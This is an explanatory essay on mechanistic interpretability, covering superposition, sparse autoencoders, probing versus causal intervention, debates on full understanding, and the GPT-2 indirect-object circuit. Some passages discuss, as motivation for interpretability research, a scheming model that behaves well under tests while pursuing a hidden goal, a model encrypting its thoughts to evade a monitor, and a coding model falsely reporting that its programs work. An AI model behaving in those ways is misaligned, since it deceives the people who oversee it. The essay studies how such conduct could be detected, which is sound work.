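# Tracing complete circuits in neural networks versus relating features to behaviour

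## What happens inside a network, and two ways of explaining it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not write the steps the trained network carries out, and for the most part nobody knows what those steps are. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining a network's internal computations and altering them to see what happens.

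Researchers explain what happens inside a network in two broad ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts and then works out what each part does, while concept-based work starts with a concept and searches the network for parts that correspond to it. Researchers also have a related disagreement about how much an explanation has to cover. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, some put immediate uses such as monitoring first and do not require a complete account, while others want complete causal understanding even where it takes substantial resources.

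A chatbot's refusal to help with a burglary can be explained in two ways. The more demanding way is to trace the computation from the words of the request, through every intermediate step, to the refusal. The other is to find an internal signal that accompanies refusals and then monitor it or turn it up and down, which can be enough.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The text "The capital of France is" will serve as an example.

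The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, from a learned table. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

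Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, several attention heads, running in parallel, move information between tokens. For the token "is", a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "is". One head might bring over the information that the country is France. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, often four times as long, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. In *Formulation*, a set of university course notes, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) explain the entries of the longer list as pattern detectors: the better the stream matches a detector's pattern, the more of a particular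 vector the MLP adds.

In symbols, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ turns the stream h into

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads have made their addition. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The model turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1, so if "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "Rome" one of 8, "Paris" comes out about 55 times as likely.

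Since every component adds to the same stream, the logit of "Paris" is a sum of contributions, one from the embedding and one from each head and each MLP. This makes transformers easier to take apart, but still not easy, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones have written. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this in very small models by multiplying the computation out into complete routes from input to output. A model with no layers has one route, from embedding straight to unembedding, and can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". One attention layer without an MLP adds a route through each head. Two such layers with 12 heads each give one direct route, 24 through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. The expansion stops working in models with MLPs, because an MLP is nonlinear, so its output for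 a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has an MLP in each of its 96 layers.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is one entry in the MLP's longer list. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not, which makes interpretability much harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

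Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes while handling a particular input. A direction is a fixed pattern across many of these numbers, and the more strongly the activations contain that pattern, the stronger the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example from word embeddings, in which gender behaves like a direction that one can add or subtract. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

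One proposed explanation for why networks spread features over many neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more than two when each was rarely active. A network can fit five features into two numbers by giving them evenly spaced directions in a plane. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. Subtracting a little from every reading and setting negative values to zero removes these false signals, as long as few features are active together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition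 remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to respond to several things for other reasons.

If features do overlap, something has to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature and each f is that feature's strength on the input at hand. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one of 4,096 in detail. In the ideal case the neuron described above comes apart into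 one feature for Korean text, another for HTTP requests and so on. The sum only approximates the original activations, however, and Bricken and colleagues left open whether features are what models are fundamentally made of or just a convenient description.

### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest way to look for a known property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model many statements labelled true or false, records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that separates the true statements from the false ones. The probe does not change the model's computation.

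Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. A common method for finding a direction is to average the activations over prompts the model refuses, then subtract the average over prompts it answers. Adding this direction while the model processes a request for a cake recipe can make it refuse, and subtracting it can make the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

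In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's activity with zero or an average to see what depends on it. If ablating a certain attention head stops the model from completing repeated phrases, the head was contributing to that ability.

Activation patching copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another to measure their effect. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the France prompt but replaces one component's activations with those from the Italy prompt. If the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is normally −4 on the France prompt and +4 on the Italy prompt, and the patch moves it from −4 to +2, then the component accounts for 6 of the 8 points of difference, or 75%. This figure includes indirect effects, because, as *A Circuit for Plural Reference*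 (2026) points out, patching also picks up components that act on the output through others. Patching cannot show what the two runs have in common, such as how the model knows that both prompts call for the name of a city.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a behaviour. The standard example comes from two-layer models without MLPs. Suppose a text contains "blue door" and later "blue" again. At the position of "door", an attention head in the first layer has already added the information that the previous token was "blue". When the model reaches the second "blue", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses that information to attend mostly to the position of "door" and raises the logit of "door". Neither head can do this alone. Barez and colleagues note that some researchers look for circuits that reproduce a behaviour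 across a whole dataset, while others trace how features affect one another for a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

### Three strengths of claim

With these tools, a researcher can make three kinds of claim about a feature and a behaviour. The weakest is an association, meaning that the feature is active when the behaviour occurs. A stronger claim, tested by intervention, is that changing the feature changes the behaviour. The strongest is an end-to-end explanation of every step from the input, through the feature, to the output, for a stated set of inputs.

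The distinction draws on an older one in statistics. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", on which evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next rung up. The lower rungs are association and intervention. The top rung holds counterfactual questions, such as whether a model that complied with a prompt would have refused that same prompt if an internal value had been different. Answering such a question is not the same as explaining the model end to end, but it requires a model of what depends on what, which an end-to-end explanation would supply.

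Predicting refusal and changing it by intervention support different claims about a layer's role. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is readable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both the activations and the outcome. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer has a causal influence under the tested conditions. There may still be other mechanisms, and the effect may not survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safety training).

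Published work often blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count is a pilot result and depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For instance, they treated "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, which many who use it may not intend. They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

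Steering provides causal evidence, although critics sometimes wrongly group it with probing as mere correlation. A researcher who adds a vector and sees refusals rise has intervened and observed an effect. But the experiment does not show which words in a normal prompt would have activated the feature, or which later heads and MLPs respond to it. The added vector may also shift several features at once, or produce refusals by a route the model does not ordinarily use. For these reasons, Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as a mechanistic explanation.

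### An example with two features

A feature can be associated with a network's output even if intervening on that feature would not change the output. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and computes its output as 3a + 0b. In all the data that researchers have collected, a and b are equal. A probe that predicts the output from a alone learns to multiply by 3, and so does a probe that uses b alone.

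| Input | a | b | True output | Probe on a | Probe on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Collected data | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Collected data | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New input | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Both probes fit the collected data perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Ablation does, because when both features equal 2, setting a to zero changes the output from 6 to 0, while setting b to zero leaves it at 6.

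The difference starts to matter in the last row. Suppose a represents how harmful a request is, b represents how alarming its wording is, and the output is the model's tendency to refuse. If someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, the wording is alarming but the request is harmless, so the model answers, even though the probe on b predicts a firm refusal.

Giving one probe both features does not help, because any two weights that add up to 3 fit the collected data exactly (3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 10 and −7, for example). A common remedy is to penalise large weights. Here, that would split the weight about equally between the features and predict roughly 6 on the new input, which is still wrong. The penalty can work when the features are less closely tied. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without a penalty predicted their target well but found directions that the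 network did not use, whereas probes fitted with one came close to the directions that intervention experiments had identified.

The same gap appears in full-sized language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only on the match to the probe and 1% for random sets. The probe therefore contained features that the model uses, but its weights alone were not enough to identify them.

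Relying on probes alone can also lead a researcher to pick the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer. Patching did change the answer in the middle layers, where probes recovered little about the count.

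Ablation can also miss differences in how networks compute the same output. In a variation on the example, two networks both output 3a on English prompts. One multiplies a by 3 directly. The other adds a to the output once directly and twice more through an intermediate unit, which shuts off when the prompt is in French. On English prompts, setting a to zero makes both outputs 0, and doubling a doubles both. On a French prompt with a equal to 2, the first network outputs 6 and the second outputs 2. A single test in French would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of running it, and knowing about the intermediate unit would give them the idea.

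An end-to-end explanation takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, complicates experiments and slows progress from one attempt to the next, according to Barez and colleagues. They add that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, not a behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. For some purposes, such an explanation may also be unnecessary. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow descriptions based on correlation could flag worrying processes inside a model, and a monitor that works on familiar inputs may need nothing more. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or giving guarantees about inputs that nobody has tested, requires much more.

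## The case for tracing the whole causal path

Researchers who want to trace the whole path treat a trained network as an undocumented program. Its parts act on one another in a definite order, so someone who works out what each part does should be able to follow a computation from start to finish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this aim in their definition of mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They require explanations to concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, follow causes to their effects, and make claims that an experiment could refute.

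### Reading an algorithm off the weights

The approach developed in work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They asked what they could learn by spending thousands of hours studying its individual neurons and weights. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

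The simplest circuit in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" detects curves. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These neurons get most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors. Each crude curve detector connects to a full detector through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. When the two detectors share an orientation, the positive weights form a curve on the grid, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore fires when the crude one responds to a piece of curve at each point along an arc.

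Suppose five cells along the arc have a weight of +1 and the other twenty have −0.5. A curve that follows the arc passes through those five cells, giving the crude detector a total of 5. A curve that crosses the arc in one cell and runs through four others gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the network sets to zero. From this we can predict that if the positive weights were moved to a different arc, the neuron would respond to that arc instead. Olah and colleagues consider claims about circuits falsifiable because such claims lead to predictions like this one. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

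Another of their circuits spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. It has one pathway for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to heads facing either way. A cruder method, such as looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, could also have worked. A researcher who knew only that a late neuron fires on photographs of dogs could not tell which method the network uses.

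Neither circuit runs all the way from the pixels to the final category. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits, but *Zoom In* does not do this for any behaviour. The curve detectors have many small input weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not know, and they could not rule out that rare images activate these neurons for some other reason. Neurons with several unrelated meanings were a bigger obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

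### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Olah and colleagues also found neurons they had not expected, called high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth. These neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. Few people would have thought to look for this property with a probe, which finds only a property someone chose in advance. Researchers who start from the weights and activations don't need a list of properties to look for.

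The defender of interpretability in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a published debate, complains that much current work assumes networks contain human concepts. The speaker thinks researchers should study a network's mathematics without projecting their expectations onto it. By the speaker's standard, they would know they had succeeded when they could write a decent language model by hand as an ordinary Python program, without any training.

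Tracing the whole causal path is attractive for safety because it might reveal a dangerous property that nobody thought to look for. But much of this advantage comes from starting without labels, which doesn't require tracing a path. A sparse autoencoder also finds features without labels, and a developer can monitor those features without knowing what activates them or what they affect.

Researchers also bring human concepts back in when they name what the search has found. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, one participant discusses a neuron that fires on French text. It might detect French, or it might do something nobody understands that only comes up in French. Several neurons in the same model look like French detectors, and the participant doubts that they all do the same job. Tracing helps because how later components use a neuron's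 output is evidence of its function. Olah and colleagues used such evidence for their curve detectors, which feed into neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

### Gao's argument

By 2025 some prominent researchers had given up on understanding neural networks completely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that its most ambitious vision was probably dead. DeepMind's team turned to problems on which it could test its progress directly, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the change. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao replied that people were exaggerating when they called the ambitious vision dead. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, wants to understand fully how neural networks work.

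Gao first argues that internal evidence can separate hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. His example is scheming, in which a model behaves well under supervision while pursuing a hidden goal. An honest model and a scheming one may give the same answers in every test, since the scheming one has a reason to pass. But if they would act differently after the tests, they must differ internally. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly wrote in 2025 that nobody can catch a model thinking deceitfully without seeing inside it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using interpretability alongside ordinary test scores to evaluate models, provided interpretability methods become trustworthy.

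Gao compares this with debugging software. Programmers often look for a bug by adding lines that print a value, running the program and guessing again. They learn one small thing from each run. A debugger pauses the program, shows its variables and lets the programmer go through it step by step. In Gao's experience, programmers then notice many wrong assumptions at once.

The comparison describes well how little a single behavioural test reveals, but it omits an important difference. Researchers can already stop a network at any layer and read every number in it. A debugger is useful because programmers know from the source code what each variable stands for, and networks have no such code. A probe also provides internal evidence, so this first argument supports looking inside a model more than tracing every step. Tracing would matter if, say, both an honest and a scheming model had a feature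 that was active during tests. Researchers would then need to know whether and how that feature changed the answer.

Gao's second argument is that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He likens the alternative to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. Suppose a developer trains a coding model to stop claiming that its programs work when they don't, and the false claims disappear in tests. The training may have made the model's reports depend on whether the program ran, or it may have made the model careful only when a prompt looks like a test. The difference would show up in real projects. The causal path matters here because the developer needs to know what the behaviour depends on.

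A commenter under the essay extends this argument to training. If developers train a model to reduce an internal signal of bad behaviour, they may weaken the signal without changing the behaviour. The commenter thinks deeper understanding may be more reliable, because developers could correct the cause of the problem. Another commenter imagines a model that encrypts its thoughts so that a monitor can't read them. A complete trace would have to include the step that decrypts them, but it is unclear whether anyone could find that step. Both comments are conjectures, with no experiments to support them.

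Gao also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, and so wants knowledge that will still apply to it. The evidence that findings carry over between networks is mixed. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which condense the text so far into a running summary of fixed size. This shows that a mechanism found in one kind of network can help people design another, but predicting what a future network will contain is harder. According to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, interpretability has mostly explained things after the fact and has shown little power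 to predict.

Even induction heads may be only broadly similar across models. Participants in the 2023 dialogue estimated that the strict copying rule, which completes "blue" with "door", accounts for 10 to 20% of what these heads contribute to a model's predictions. If the rest differs between models, researchers would have to redo much of a full explanation for each new model.

Finally, Gao argues that researchers can measure progress even without an exact definition of full understanding. To test an explanation of a feature, they can use it to predict the feature's activations, put the predicted values into the model and see whether performance falls. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero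 on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them stricter.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two sets of results. In 2022, researchers found a circuit that a language model uses to work out which of two names completes a sentence. The circuit contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and the researchers left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also used a harder test. It replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, whereas the earlier work used an average over prompts for the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is made harder because the newer circuits come from models trained to have mostly zero weights, which OpenAI's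 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes.

Papers that use stricter tests also tend to look less impressive, and Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) describes a similar problem with judging interpretability by its performance on practical tasks, because work then survives if it beat methods that need fewer resources, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding.

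### One prompt, one task or every input

Gao's arguments require end-to-end explanations of very different sets of inputs. The smallest set is a single prompt. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave one dangerous answer needs to know every step that led to it but can ignore other prompts. An explanation of a task, such as choosing between two names, has to work on sentences the researchers never examined, but it can fail outside the task. "Full understanding" suggests an explanation that covers every input the model could receive.

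| Purpose | Inputs the explanation has to cover |
|---|---|
| Finding out why a model gave one bad answer | That prompt |
| Knowing when a safety method will fail | The task, including the conditions in which people will use the model |
| Finding mechanisms that recur in later models | One task, in several models |
| Measuring progress | The task that the test uses |
| Showing that a model is never scheming | Every input |

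Moving from explaining single tasks to explaining every input is the hardest step. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each of many small regions of the data but no single explanation for the whole. If so, they would need a way to tell which explanation applied to a new input, and an input outside all the regions would have no explanation.

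The 2023 dialogue takes up how complete an explanation of a whole model would have to be. The participants measure completeness through the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts text. They replace the model, or part of it, with what the explanation says it does, and calculate

share explained = (L_baseline − L_explanation) / (L_baseline − L_model),

where the baseline is something crude, such as predicting each word from its overall frequency. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7, a leading model 2.0 and its predecessor 2.1. An explanation that reaches 2.1 scores 4.9/5, or 98%, and yet it may leave out everything the new model can do that its predecessor could not. One participant estimates that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is about this size, and therefore wants explanations to reach about 99%. Existing ones fall far short. For one attention head in GPT-2 Small, researchers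 could account for 77% of the effect by saying that it suppresses copying, and only 30 to 40% with a more specific explanation.

Another participant replies that the differences that matter for safety probably lie in a few crucial places, where the better model is right and the weaker one is wrong. Researchers could then study those places without explaining 99% of everything. But the participant thinks that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature in the model would require explaining something like 99.9%.

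### Whether anyone can hold all the detail

The main objection posted under Gao's essay is that full understanding is probably impossible. The commenter considers two things the phrase could mean. The first is that one person can answer any question about the model without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks no one could do this, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold. The second is that a person can answer any particular question given plenty of time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires the full detail.

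A defender could settle for good arguments that fall short of proof. The commenter was once more hopeful about these, but now thinks they are also hard to make in practice. One reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has ablated. If a component adds 4 points to the logit of the right answer, and later components add 3 extra points once it is gone, ablating it lowers the logit by only 1. Another reason is negative heads, which are attention heads that lower the logit of the answer the rest of the model favours. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call the approach ambitious after giving up so much.

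One possible reply is to have a machine keep track of the detail. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to understand another model and answer people's questions about it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an assistant with two parts. One compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the other predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. "End-to-end" here means that developers train the assistant as a single system with a single objective, not that anyone has traced the steps from input to output. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* predicts that a large enough assistant, trained on enough data, would come to understand the model completely. Even then, people would have to trust an assistant whose own workings they did not understand.

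A researcher can also sometimes rule out hidden structure without keeping every detail in mind. In the earlier example of a network that computes 3a + 0b, the zero weight proves that b never affects the output. Models with mostly zero weights allow more arguments of this kind. In ordinary networks, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a researcher would have to show that thousands of small effects never add up to a large one.

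Other defenders of interpretability give up on complete understanding. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that understanding AI systems down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable. The commenter who expects deeper understanding to withstand training pressure would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the attempt because success, though uncertain, would be very valuable.

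The objection is strongest against the hope of proving that a model never schemes, because only that purpose requires covering every input. An investigator could still catch a model scheming on a particular prompt, and Gao's tests of progress work on narrow tasks even if no one ever understands a whole model. Knowledge from this research may also carry over to future systems. The evidence for that is thin, but even the objector thinks many of these research directions are more likely than others to apply to very different future systems. Gao's second argument gives the best reason to trace paths in particular, because a developer can learn what a safety method depends on in one task without explaining the rest of the model.

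## Tracing paths between attention heads

The 2022 circuit that Gao used as a standard of comparison is the best-known attempt to trace a path through a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The logit of the right name was higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

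A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do something similar.

### How the circuit arrives at the name

Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, starting from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer. In the table, "John 1" and "John 2" are the two occurrences of the repeated name.

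| Type of head | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | John 2 | John 1 | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | John 1 | Records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | John 2 | "went" | Gives the same signal by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | John 2 | Steers the name movers away from John 1 |
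| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Mary | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Mary | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly replace the name movers if those fail |

The circuit first detects that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend back to the first one and add a signal to the residual stream. The induction heads supply the same information with help from the previous token heads. In other texts, induction heads would use this match to predict that "went" comes next, but here later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John".

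All of this information is at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) move it there. The name movers then copy whichever name they attend to, and this information leads them to put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads therefore act on the name movers' attention, not on the answer itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 wrongly described them as suppressing the logit of the repeated name.

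### Measuring the effect of a patch

To measure how much a component matters, researchers use activation patching between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in some chosen respect. The result is the change in the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it also reveals components that work against the right answer. Researchers often put the result on a common scale:

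effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A value of 1 means the patched model behaves as it does on the clean prompt, and 0 means it behaves as it does on the corrupted one.

The S-inhibition heads provide an example. Suppose the corrupted prompt has Mary do the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". On clean prompts the logit difference averages 3.55. The corrupted prompts are ordinary sentences of the same kind with the roles exchanged, so theirs should average about −3.55. Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts but took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from corrupted ones, and the logit difference fell to −3.16. On the common scale this is

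(−3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.39 / 7.10 ≈ 0.05.

Only about 5% of the clean behaviour survived, although the researchers had overwritten just 4 heads out of 144.

They also separated the signal into the position of the repeated name and the name itself. Swapping the names in the first clause changes where the repeated name first appears but not which name it is. Patching from these prompts gave a logit difference of −0.99, or 36% on the scale. Patching from prompts that changed the name but not the position gave 1.77, or 75%. The heads therefore pass on mostly the position rather than the name.

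In these experiments the researchers used noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, and the two methods can identify different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component C that reads from components A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, so denoising misses both. If either one is enough, denoising finds both and noising misses both.

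The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching reveals only what differs between the two runs. Swapping two names helps locate the heads that track who gave the drink.

### Patching one connection at a time

Since ordinary patching includes what a head does through later heads, it does not show which component passes information to which. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes what a single head, the sender, contributes to a chosen receiver:

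1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held at its clean value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Let everything after it compute normally and measure the logit difference.

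Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through them. The effect can still pass through MLPs, which the procedure recomputes.

Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt, so that no name was repeated. They worked backwards from the output. They first took the logits as receiver and tried every head as sender. Corrupting 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, the name mover heads, caused a large drop in the logit difference. They then took the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to, as receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they patched the information that the S-inhibition heads collect and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

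Path patching shows that one head affects another but not what either does, so each type of head needed further tests. For the name movers, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Corrupting head 10.7 or 11.10 had the opposite effect and made the model more confident in "Mary", so these heads normally lower the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that such negative heads limit the model's confidence because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

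To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers ablated the three they knew of. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected eight of these as backup heads. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally and two had followed the subject. One possible cause of the takeover is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Such self-repair makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete.

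### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when only a given set of heads works normally. They ablated every other head by replacing its output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, and the scores depend partly on this choice.

The first test, behavioural faithfulness, asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model:

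|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. However, a table in the paper's appendix gives 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be 74%.

Faithfulness can miss part of a mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either one passes the test alone. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model:

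|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.

In the example, removing the circuit the researcher found leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model can still do the task with the other copy. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million sets of heads that could be removed, too many to test. The gap between the circuit and the model was small when random sets or sets of a single type of head were removed from both. A search that added heads one by one to make this gap as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, so they gave little idea of what the circuit was missing.

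The third test, minimality, looks for passengers. For each head v there should be some set K such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

Removing name mover 9.9 lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.26, a change equal to 10% of the model's score. Removing backup head 9.0, with other heads already removed, lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41. Each head's removal changes the score by at least 1% of the model's score, which is a low threshold.

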